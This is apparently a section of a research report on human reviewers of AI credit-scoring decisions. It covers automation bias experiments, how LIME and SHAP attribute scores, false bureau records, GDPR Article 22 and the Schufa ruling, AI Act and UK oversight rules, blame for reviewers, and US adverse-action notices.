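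The best threshold also differs between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a threshold other than 50%, and that giving each specialist their own threshold would raise accuracy by 2.5 points. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) is a registered plan to test this in a second trial with 200 to 300 specialists, but the registry lists no results. When the specialists in the first trial could choose their own display, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a threshold and 35 chose no AI.

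The most important limit for lenders with doubtful data is that these specialists had no information the system lacked. Following the system would have produced 82% correct decisions, so departing from it was, on average, a mistake, and the threshold helped by making departures rarer. If the score is based on somebody else's debt, the same display will make reviewers more likely to accept the error. The display also hides how close the applicant was to the threshold, which a reviewer needs to know after discovering that one of the debts is not the applicant's.

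Other evidence is mixed. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from hiding the exact score when online participants checked facts. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that in some settings, hiding detail always rules out the best achievable result. Experts may also not respond much to small differences in a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, found that arbitrary variation in the score barely changed admissions decisions.

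A lender can go further and keep the recommendation from the person who prepares the case. Lu's research summary describes a procurement trial at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers who received AI recommendations directly put in less effort, and costs rose. When only their managers received the recommendations, the buyers worked harder. The Colombian credit committees also worked harder when they knew a score was coming but had not yet seen it. A loan officer who prepares a file for a committee is in much the same position as the buyers, though nobody seems to have run this version of the trial in lending.

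### How LIME and SHAP divide a score

The reasons a reviewer sees often come from a feature-attribution method, which assigns each input a share of the result. Two common methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another, and runs the lender's model on each. It then looks for a simple equation that gives nearly the same answers close to the real application. If *f* is the lender's model, *g* the simple equation and π(*z*) a weight that is larger for copies *z* more like the original, LIME chooses *g* to make

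Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

as small as possible, usually with a limit on the number of inputs in *g*. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They depend on which copies the software happened to draw and on what it treats as similar, so two runs can give different reasons for the same refusal.

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two inputs, her missed payments and her debts. SHAP calculates the model's average estimate with neither of her values, with each one alone, and with both, filling in any missing values from other applicants.

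| Her values that the model uses | Average estimate of risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8% |
| Missed payments only | 20% |
| Debts only | 12% |
| Both | 30% |

If missed payments come first, they add 12 points, from 8% to 20%. If they come after the debts, they add 18, from 12% to 30%. SHAP averages the two to get 15 points. The debts add 4 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, for an average of 7. The two shares add up to 22 points, the difference between the applicant's 30% and the average of 8%.

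With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average estimate when the model uses only those inputs. The fraction counts how often *S* comes before *i* when one lists the inputs in every possible order. A model with 17 inputs, like the one that Pratama and Tseng built, has 131,072 sets to consider, so practical software relies on shortcuts or samples.

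A lender can also present reasons in other ways. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares SHAP-style shares in a loan task with three alternatives: the most similar past applicants, a rule that covers the case, and altered versions of the application that would have changed the result. Each takes the applicant's data as given.

### An accurate explanation of a false record

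Suppose the applicant in the table has never missed a payment, but the credit bureau has put three missed payments by a woman with a similar name in her file. The lender refuses her because her 30% score is above its 14% cut-off, and the reviewer's screen shows "three missed payments: +15 points" as the main reason.

That is an accurate account of how the model reached its estimate, and a better explanation method would not reveal the problem. The method uses only the model and its input values. Another applicant who really had missed three payments, and whose other values were the same, would get an identical explanation. To tell the two applicants apart, the reviewer needs a fact that the model never received, such as the name of the company that reported the payments or the address on its account.

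The false record may not produce the contradiction that helped Lu's evaluators either, because missed payments are consistent with high debts. The reviewer can notice the error only if the screen also shows a fact that conflicts with the record, for example that the missed payments were on a car loan and the applicant doesn't drive. This may be one reason explanations worked better when evaluators had more information.

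Attribution can also lead a reviewer to count one record twice, because SHAP may give separate shares to missed payments and to an outside credit score that fell because of them.

If a reviewer discovers the mistake, the lender has to run the model again on the corrected file, with no missed payments, because the explanation alone can't supply the corrected estimate. The new estimate might be 11%, which would change the recommendation to approval. A reviewer might instead subtract the 15 points from 30%, get 15%, which is still just above the cut-off, and uphold the refusal. Subtraction can give the wrong estimate because the 15 points are an average over two orders, and SHAP measured them against typical applicants, some of whom have missed payments themselves.

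### Experiments that show people the source

No lending experiment seems to have varied what reviewers could see about the data's supplier, its age or how well it matched the applicant while keeping the data itself the same. Loan experiments usually vary the explanation instead. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, participants judge applicants from 11 facts, including income and credit history, and can question an assistant about the AI's advice.

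*Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports the nearest test in credit, an online experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on whether consumers could spot credit decisions that were wrong because of incorrect data or flawed logic. The FCA found that the effect of an explanation depended on the type of error. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA, a list of the data that the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. Loan officers might cope better with such a list than the public, but the result is a warning to lenders that expect reviewers to catch bad records just because they are on the screen.

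In another of Lu's trials, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model's help from none to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, qualified borrowers did better and default rates did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications became so alike in style that evaluators could learn less about the borrowers from them. Evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, and the loans they approved performed worse. An accompanying mathematical model suggests that evaluators can do worse still when they are unsure how common AI-written applications are. Because the trial changed the text as well as its origin, it cannot show how reviewers would respond to a label giving the origin of unchanged text.

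Experiments outside lending have tested citations more directly. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) had 90 people whose work involved data analysis rate ten statements about an online shop's visitors, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code behind them, and a third saw citations that laid out each step of the calculation in plain form. Ratings ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

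| Display | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without any support, people trusted the wrong statements at least as much as the correct ones. The citations seem to have reversed this, but the display also marked each wrong claim, and the step that conflicted with it, in red, so much of the drop to −2.17 may come from the red marks rather than the citations. The code had no such marks and still lowered the rating of wrong statements by 1.6 points, which is better evidence that people can use visible workings to find errors themselves. However, the participants' only task was to judge accuracy, and a reviewer with a queue of applications may never open a citation.

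Law and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general factual questions. Clickable sources made people rely more on a language model's correct answers and less on its incorrect ones, especially when the display highlighted inconsistencies. In both experiments, sources worked best when something pointed out the conflict. A credit file might therefore flag an account whose address differs from the applicant's, since a supplier's name alone does not show most reviewers that anything is wrong.

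A citation can also reassure a reviewer more than it should. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, concludes that finding a number in the cited source is poor evidence that the number came from that source. It also found that most of the numbers a cautious checker could not verify were in fact traceable. A reviewer who treats "source not confirmed" as "false" would therefore reject a lot of sound data.

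Even a reviewer who reads a source label correctly often can't decide from the label alone. The applicant with the three missed payments has a 30% risk of default if they are hers and an 11% risk if they are not. Suppose the label shows that the bureau matched the payments to her without an identity number, and the lender knows that a quarter of such matches are wrong. Her risk is then about 25%, the weighted average of the two figures, which is still far above the cut-off. The label alone would justify approving her only if the chance of a wrong match were at least about 83%.

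The label is more useful as a reason to check. If the payments turn out to be someone else's, the lender can make a loan with an 11% risk, which by the earlier figures earns an average of €2.30 per €100, or €230 on a €10,000 loan. This happens in one case out of four, so a check that settles the question is worth about €58. Asking the company that reported the payments for the borrower's date of birth should cost much less.

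## When human approval counts as a decision, and who answers for it

A lender that skips such a check still has the reviewer's approval on file, and that approval has consequences under European law. A refusal is an ordinary business decision if a person really made it, but stricter rules apply if the software made it and a person only confirmed the result.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

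Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the Schufa judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition, so a lender can break the law even if the applicant never objects.

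The prohibition has three exceptions. A lender may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant request human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

If a reviewer genuinely decides before the applicant hears the result, Article 22 does not cover the lender's decision. If the refusal was automated, having an employee reconsider it afterward is one of the safeguards that make the automation lawful. The bank employees in the ECB's workshops who only explain a decision on request neither make the decision nor reconsider it.

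Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, but a lender cannot avoid it just by having someone click "approve" on each one. Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 that require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*. By that standard, a German front-desk employee who passes on a red light is not meaningfully involved, because the bank gives them effectively no discretion. An analyst who weighs a yellow case and can disregard the rating does make the decision. Article 22 may therefore apply to some of a bank's applicants and not to others.

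In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the prohibition by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, and for telling drivers too little about it, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on a lender whose employees approve nearly every recommendation.

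### When the score is already the decision

The Schufa case concerned an earlier step. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after Schufa gave it negative information about her. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

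On Schufa's view, the bureau would have owed OQ no explanation of her score because it had decided nothing. The lender could not have given her one either, because lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates a score.

The CJEU closed this gap by applying the three conditions of Article 22 to the score itself. First, there must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include calculating someone's probability of repayment. Second, the decision must be solely automated, as Schufa's calculation was. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The CJEU considered this condition met because the referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the bureau therefore makes an automated decision by producing it.

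Even if a loan officer at the bank reads the whole file and signs the refusal, the bureau may have made an automated decision about the applicant. The court looked for human involvement in the bureau's scoring, not in the bank's refusal of the loan.

The judgment shifts some responsibility to the credit bureau that produces the score, though the lender still answers for its own decision. The bureau must itself qualify for one of the three exceptions and give the applicant the safeguards that come with it. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it will probably have to rely on consent or national law. Germany has a provision on credit scoring, but the referring court seriously doubted that it was enough, since it regulates how companies use scores and not how bureaus produce them. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back for the German court to settle that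 question.

Under the German provision, whether a company may use a credit score can also depend on the origin of a record. In the version that the CJEU quotes, a company may use a bureau score that reflects an unpaid debt only if the debt meets one of five conditions. One is that a court has ruled on the debt in a judgment. Another is that the borrower never contested the debt and the creditor sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned that a bureau might take the debt into account. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether the creditor sent the reminders, and so may approve a refusal based on a score that the bank had no right to use.

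The CJEU set no percentage for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores doesn't show that the score was decisive, because the rest of the file may have pointed to the same result. Suppose reviewers refuse 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. This resembles the pattern in the judgment, but if the reviewers would have refused 900 of the same applicants without seeing the score, the score made little difference to the total. A lender could check this by having reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score, as the Colombian credit committees did.

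The bureau knows even less, because it generally can't see how a lender uses its scores. The same score may be an automated decision at one bank and only a piece of evidence at another. If a bank feeds the score into its own model with many other variables, the bank's estimate may determine the result instead. The bank must then answer for its own automated decision, unless a reviewer genuinely decides.

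### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 22 depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while the EU's AI Act deals with what that person must be able to do. The Act treats AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, which subjects it to a long list of duties. Loans to companies fall outside this category, although a sole trader counts as an individual. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. The traffic-light systems in the German case study may therefore fall outside the Act, since managers said the systems applied fixed rules, but Article 22 still covers them.

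Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to build systems that people can effectively oversee. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, the provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

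Article 26 applies to deployers, the organizations that use AI, so it covers the lender. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support and, to the extent that it controls the input data, make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The data requirement doesn't help much with a false record, because a bureau's data can be representative as a whole and still include another woman's missed payments in an applicant's file. The lender may also argue that it doesn't control that file. The GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate covers part of this gap.

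The AI Act is apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The two legal scholars welcome the attention to psychology but doubt that the Act puts the duty on the right party. Only Article 14 mentions automation bias, and it binds the provider. Yet the deployer controls many of the causes of this bias, such as workload, training and how the organization holds people accountable. For example, a model vendor can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce a loan officer's caseload.

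Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will only issue such a warning. They argue that this would not satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight, and that lenders should share the duty as far as they control the causes. The Joint Research Centre experiment supports their concern, since a warning about the discriminatory system did not measurably change how professionals used it.

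A warning that does work can lead reviewers to override too often. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, so a cautious provider has a reason to push them in that direction. The earlier reviewers detected 30% of wrong recommendations and overturned 2% of correct ones, which left accuracy at 94.6%. If a warning raises these rates to 40% and 4%, they will fix 20 errors in 1,000 cases but create 38, and accuracy will fall to 93.2%. Their automation bias will have declined, but applicants and the lender will be worse off. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted such errors in order to keep people in charge, although the errors harm applicants whose good recommendations a reviewer overturns.

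Proving a violation will be difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval can't show that a reviewer suffers from automation bias. Even a long run of approvals may only mean that the system is good. Judging whether the reviewer should have disagreed requires knowing the right answer, and a lender usually doesn't know it for refused applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. For example, an expert could conclude that a reviewer who approved 60 refusals in an hour gave them too little attention, without knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

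None of these duties binds lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed them. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses the regulation affects, and the amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the parts of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

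The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the old guidelines' objection to token review is now part of the law.

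In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how it interprets this phrase. A person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. They need the ability to influence the decision, the authority to change it, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. They should also take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects all this for every decision, along with a record of what the person did.

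This is more exact than anything in Article 22, and it makes some common arrangements easier to judge. The table shows how the draft would probably apply to five of them.

| What the employee does | Meaningful involvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on a red light | No | Has no authority to change it |
| Checks one refusal in twenty | Not for the other nineteen | Nobody reviews them |
| Reconsiders a refusal after a complaint | No | The lender has already applied the decision |
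| May change the result but sees only a score | Doubtful | Can't weigh the data behind it |
| Weighs the file and may change the result | Yes, with suitable training | Meets every criterion |

The fourth row matters most for data of uncertain origin. A loan officer with full authority and plenty of time may still be unable to take into account the data behind a score, because the bureau never sent it. The ICO does not require a reviewer to trace each record to its source. But it warns that profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as a credit score) can be so complex that reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge. It also tells organizations to consider how heavily a decision depends on profiling.

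The guidance is not final. The ICO began consulting on it on 31 March 2026, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as preparation for a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also override any general test, because *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act lets them specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) for the draft mentions evidence that organizations currently apply the idea inconsistently.

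Failing the test has milder consequences for British lenders than for European ones. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender may generally fully automate a refusal if it informs the applicant and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British lender therefore has less reason to employ someone merely to make an automated decision look human.

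It is unclear whether a British court would follow the Schufa judgment, because CJEU rulings made since Brexit don't bind it. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what someone does. A credit bureau's score could easily fit that definition.

### What each party knows and can change

Legal tests determine which rules apply to a refusal, but not who is at fault when the refusal turns out to be wrong. At least five parties contribute to a typical decision, and each has a different view of it.

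| Party | What it usually knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | What is on the screen and what the applicant says | The result in one case, if the lender allows it |
| Lender | Its own rules, its contracts and how approved loans turned out | The cut-off, the screen, the workload and which data it buys |
| Model vendor | How the model turns data into an estimate | The model and its instructions |
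| Score producer | Who supplied each entry and how it matched, if it kept a record | The file and the score |
| Data supplier | The contract, the payments and any complaint from the customer | The original entry |

None of the five can see the whole chain. The phone company knows whether a customer disputed her bill, but not that a lender has just refused her a mortgage because of the debt. The vendor may have built an excellent model and never learn that a bureau is giving it someone else's debts. The reviewer is often the only one who hears the applicant say that a record is wrong, but has the least power to correct it.

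The lender has the most control, even though it doesn't know the most. It can buy full reports instead of bare scores, show reviewers the supplier's name, and give them time to ask questions. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the ICO has warned companies that they remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts by itself. A contract may let a lender recover money from its vendor, but it doesn't remove the lender's duties toward an applicant.

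Some errors, though, are much cheaper for the bureau to prevent than for lenders to catch. If ten lenders each spend €15 checking the same doubtful entry, they pay €150 for something the bureau could correct once for all of them. Lenders also cannot rely on each other, because one that clears up the mistake for its own purposes may never tell the bureau. This is a practical argument for the CJEU's approach, separate from what applicants are entitled to know.

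### Four conditions for blaming a reviewer

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people deserve blame only for what they control, and only if they know or should know what they are doing. In an office, control depends largely on authority and time, so there are four conditions for blaming a reviewer.

Knowledge means having some reason to suspect the recommendation. A reviewer who sees only "three missed payments" has no such reason unless the applicant produces bank statements showing that every payment was made. Control means that the reviewer's action could have made a difference. If the lender's software sends every override to a manager who always reverses it, the reviewer has no control, whatever the job description says. Authority means official permission to act. An employee who knows how to get around a block in the software may still be breaking the bank's rules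 by doing so.

Managers easily overlook whether reviewers have enough time, because a shortage doesn't have to be written into any rule. Suppose a lender expects 40 files in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. If ten of them contain an entry that takes half an hour to trace, the tracing takes five hours and leaves four and a half minutes per file for everything else. A reviewer in this position can either be careful with a few applicants or meet the target, and the lender made that choice by setting the target.

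Ignorance isn't always an excuse. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who injures a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because he failed to read a medical journal. Many people would say that he is to blame for the injury if he is to blame for not reading the journal. A loan officer who skipped training on mixed files is in a similar position. If the bank never offered the training, the culpable ignorance belongs to its managers instead.

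Moral blame also differs from legal liability, which can fall on a company without anyone having behaved badly. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, justify liability on the grounds that it compensates victims and deters misconduct. They argue that human oversight serves these aims because it involves a person who can be held liable, unlike an AI system.

In lending, both reasons for liability, compensation and deterrence, apply mostly to the company. A loan officer could hardly compensate an applicant who lost a house purchase, and deterrence works only on someone who can behave differently. Making reviewers personally liable may also backfire, because it would give those who already fear blame for a default more reason to follow the system. Corrêa and colleagues' argument is sounder for the duty to explain a decision, since a reviewer can at least be asked why they agreed.

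### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies people's work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when blame ignores these conditions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

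One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators took much of the blame for the accident, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

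When "three missed payments" appears on a reviewer's screen, it shows only that somebody reported three missed payments and that the bureau attached them to this applicant. A reviewer will naturally take it to mean that she missed them. If the lender turns her down and that later proves wrong, its records will name the person who approved the refusal but may not name the company that sent the report.

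The comparison is limited because Elish's cases were disasters with public investigations, whereas a wrongful refusal usually goes unnoticed. Reviewers risk more blame if they override a refusal and the borrower defaults. The crumple zone in lending therefore probably works more through the expectation of punishment than through punishment itself, as reviewers learn to agree with the system to avoid blame.

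### Does requiring a human make a flawed system respectable?

Ben Green, whose loan experiments with Yiling Chen came up earlier, extends the criticism from individual blame to policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two faults. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting a bad recommendation. By assuming that people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and let those responsible for the algorithms blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

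Lending is an example of the second fault. If a lender refuses an applicant automatically, she may rely on Article 22 to obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the lender adds a reviewer who has enough authority to satisfy the law but agrees with nearly every recommendation, Article 22 no longer protects the applicant. She may then have fewer rights than under full automation, unless another law provides them. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part.

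Researcher Johannes Walter of ZEW, a German economic research institute, shares the concern. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," he said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

Green wants to put the burden of proof on institutions rather than simply remove the human. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

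Defenders of human oversight accept much of his evidence but draw a milder conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that democracies have long depended on fallible officials and learned to design institutions that account for their failings. He proposes doing the same for overseers, for example by making them justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide in groups. Corrêa and colleagues list overreliance, lack of time and lack of knowledge as objections to human oversight, but still prefer to have the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also fault the AI Act for providing too little organizational-level oversight.

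The evidence from lending doesn't fully support either side. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre experiment did worse than their algorithm, as Green would expect. But Lu's evaluators improved on their algorithm when they had both rich information and the algorithm's reasons, so the claim that people can't do the job is too strong. Their success seems to depend on arrangements that a lender could test in advance. This supports Green's burden of proof even if one rejects his pessimism. A lender that wants its human review to count should have to show that the review works. Green has a public vote in mind for government agencies, but for lenders a bank supervisor could demand the evidence instead.

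In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned whether keeping a human in the loop is a good way to govern AI. They suggested that it matters more that the firm remains accountable overall (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's June consultation report distinguishes six forms of human oversight, from approving every decision to setting general direction, and includes mechanisms for stopping a system or contesting its output. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* adds that the FSB wants institutions to define roles and responsibilities clearly.

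Overall accountability has an advantage over approval by a reviewer, because it covers the people who buy the data and set the workload. But when a whole firm is responsible, it can be hard to identify any one person who is. British banking law addresses this by requiring banks to assign their main areas of business to named senior managers, who can face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A senior manager responsible for credit decisions has good reason to ask how many errors the reviewers catch. However, senior managers don't read applications, and their accountability doesn't help an applicant with a false record unless it leads them to pay for someone who can find the error.

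### Approving a refusal based on an untraceable record

The applicant discussed earlier has another woman's three missed payments in her bureau file. They raise her estimated risk of default from 11% to 30%. She tells the reviewer that the payments aren't hers. The reviewer's screen doesn't show who reported them, and the reviewer approves the recommended refusal.

In the UK, this approval might not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft, even if the reviewer had the power to change the result. The reviewer knew only that the decisive record existed, so they could not properly take it into account. In the EU, the bank could argue that a person considered the case and made the decision. But if the bank refuses nearly everyone with such a score, the bureau may itself have made an automated decision before the file reached the bank.

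Who is at fault for the missing source depends on why it is missing. If the bank bought a report that names the supplier but left the name off the screen, the bank is at fault. If the bureau knows the supplier but keeps it secret, the bureau has to justify the secrecy, and the bank has to justify buying data on those terms. If nobody recorded the source, the bureau can't trace the entry to correct it and should not sell it as a fact about the applicant. In all three cases the supplier may also have made a mistake, but nobody can ask the supplier about it without knowing its name.

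The reviewer didn't cause any of this, but that alone doesn't clear them of blame. They knew that the applicant disputed the record and that they couldn't check it. They didn't have to approve the loan, because even if one in four such matches is wrong, refusal is still correct by the lender's calculations until somebody finds out more. But they owed the applicant an attempt to find out, or at least a note that the record was in dispute.

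Whether they could make that attempt depends on the lender. Suppose one bank lets reviewers put a case on hold, gives them a contact at the bureau and doesn't count held cases against their targets. A reviewer there who ignores the applicant and clicks "approve" meets all four conditions for blame. At a second bank, the screen offers only "approve" and "override", and the reviewer has 12 minutes. If that reviewer clicks "approve" on the same false record, the managers who designed the job are mostly at fault, even though only the reviewer's name is on the refusal.

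## Giving applicants reasons and correcting wrong data

The woman with three missed payments on her file knew that they were somebody else's, which her reviewer couldn't see on the screen. Asking the applicant is often the easiest way to check a credit file, because applicants know at once whether they ever had the loan in question. But most applicants never speak to a reviewer. They can object only if the lender tells them which fact counted against them, and the objection achieves little unless someone corrects the record and the lender reconsiders the application.

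### The two American notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements it, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify a consumer of its decision. The lender can state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give its principal reasons, and "failed to reach a qualifying score" isn't specific enough.

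The duty applies whether a person or a model refused the loan. According to the regulation's official commentary, a lender that refuses an application based on its score must give reasons from the factors it scored. If the score falls in a "gray band" (the American counterpart of the German banks' yellow light) and a person then refuses the application, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the person's assessment. A reviewer who turns down a restaurant owner because of a dislike of restaurants therefore can't give only the model's reasons.

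The reasons can still contain very little detail. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give "delinquent past or present credit obligations" as the reason without saying which obligations were delinquent or when. The woman with the wrong payments on her file would learn that the lender thinks she pays late, but not that this is based on a car loan she never had.

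A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), supplies some of what is missing. It applies when a refusal is based even partly on a report from a consumer reporting agency, the act's term for credit bureaus and similar companies. The lender must then give the applicant the agency's name and contact details, along with any credit score it used. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her file and that she can dispute its contents. The notice must say that the agency did not make the decision, which is nearly the opposite of the EU top court's position on Schufa.

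Lenders usually combine the two notices in one letter, but the applicant still has to order her credit file and work out which entry the lender meant. This is because the ECOA notice states a reason without its source, and the consumer reporting agency named in the FCRA notice may hold hundreds of entries. The FCRA does require the agency to disclose the sources of the information in her file, so a persistent applicant can trace a reason such as "delinquent obligations" to a particular car lender, even though many reviewers cannot trace it that far from their own screens.

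An applicant who gets a loan on worse terms is less likely to look for errors in her data than one who is denied. If she accepts a counteroffer at a higher interest rate, ECOA does not entitle her to reasons. The FCRA may entitle her to a notice that her credit report affected the price, but lenders can often avoid sending one by giving all applicants their credit scores instead. She may therefore never learn that a false record raised her rate by two percentage points.

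### What a successful dispute changes

When a consumer disputes an entry, the agency must investigate it free of charge, normally within 30 days. It must pass the dispute to the supplier, which must also investigate. The agency must then correct or delete anything it finds to be inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify.

An agency's duty to delete what it cannot verify should remove records of unknown origin, because nobody can verify an entry without knowing where it came from. In practice, the outcome depends largely on how little the agency accepts as verification, and Equifax usually accepted a two-digit code from the supplier. The consumer can also dispute the entry directly with the supplier, but only if she knows who the supplier is. If the dispute fails, she can add a short statement to her file, but such statements generally don't affect credit scores, and a reviewer who sees only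 the score won't know the statement exists.

A successful dispute does not reopen the lender's decision. After deleting an entry, the agency has to notify an earlier recipient of the report only if the consumer asks it to and, for reports obtained for lending, only if the recipient got the report within the past six months. The FCRA does not require the lender to act on that notice. The consumer may still have to apply again, perhaps after the house she wanted has been sold.

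### The withdrawn circulars and the new Regulation B

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. A circular explains how the agency interprets a law but does not itself create a duty. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the 2022 circular covered lenders that use such algorithms "in any aspect" of their credit decisions. Adding a human reviewer would therefore not have taken a lender outside it. Its main point was that lenders may not use a model too opaque for them to give specific reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defense.

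The 2023 circular covered the CFPB's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. Copying a reason from the list is not enough if it is not the actual reason, PYMNTS reported at the time. In the circular's example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. A lender that tells her she has "insufficient projected income" probably breaks the law, even though profession and income are related.

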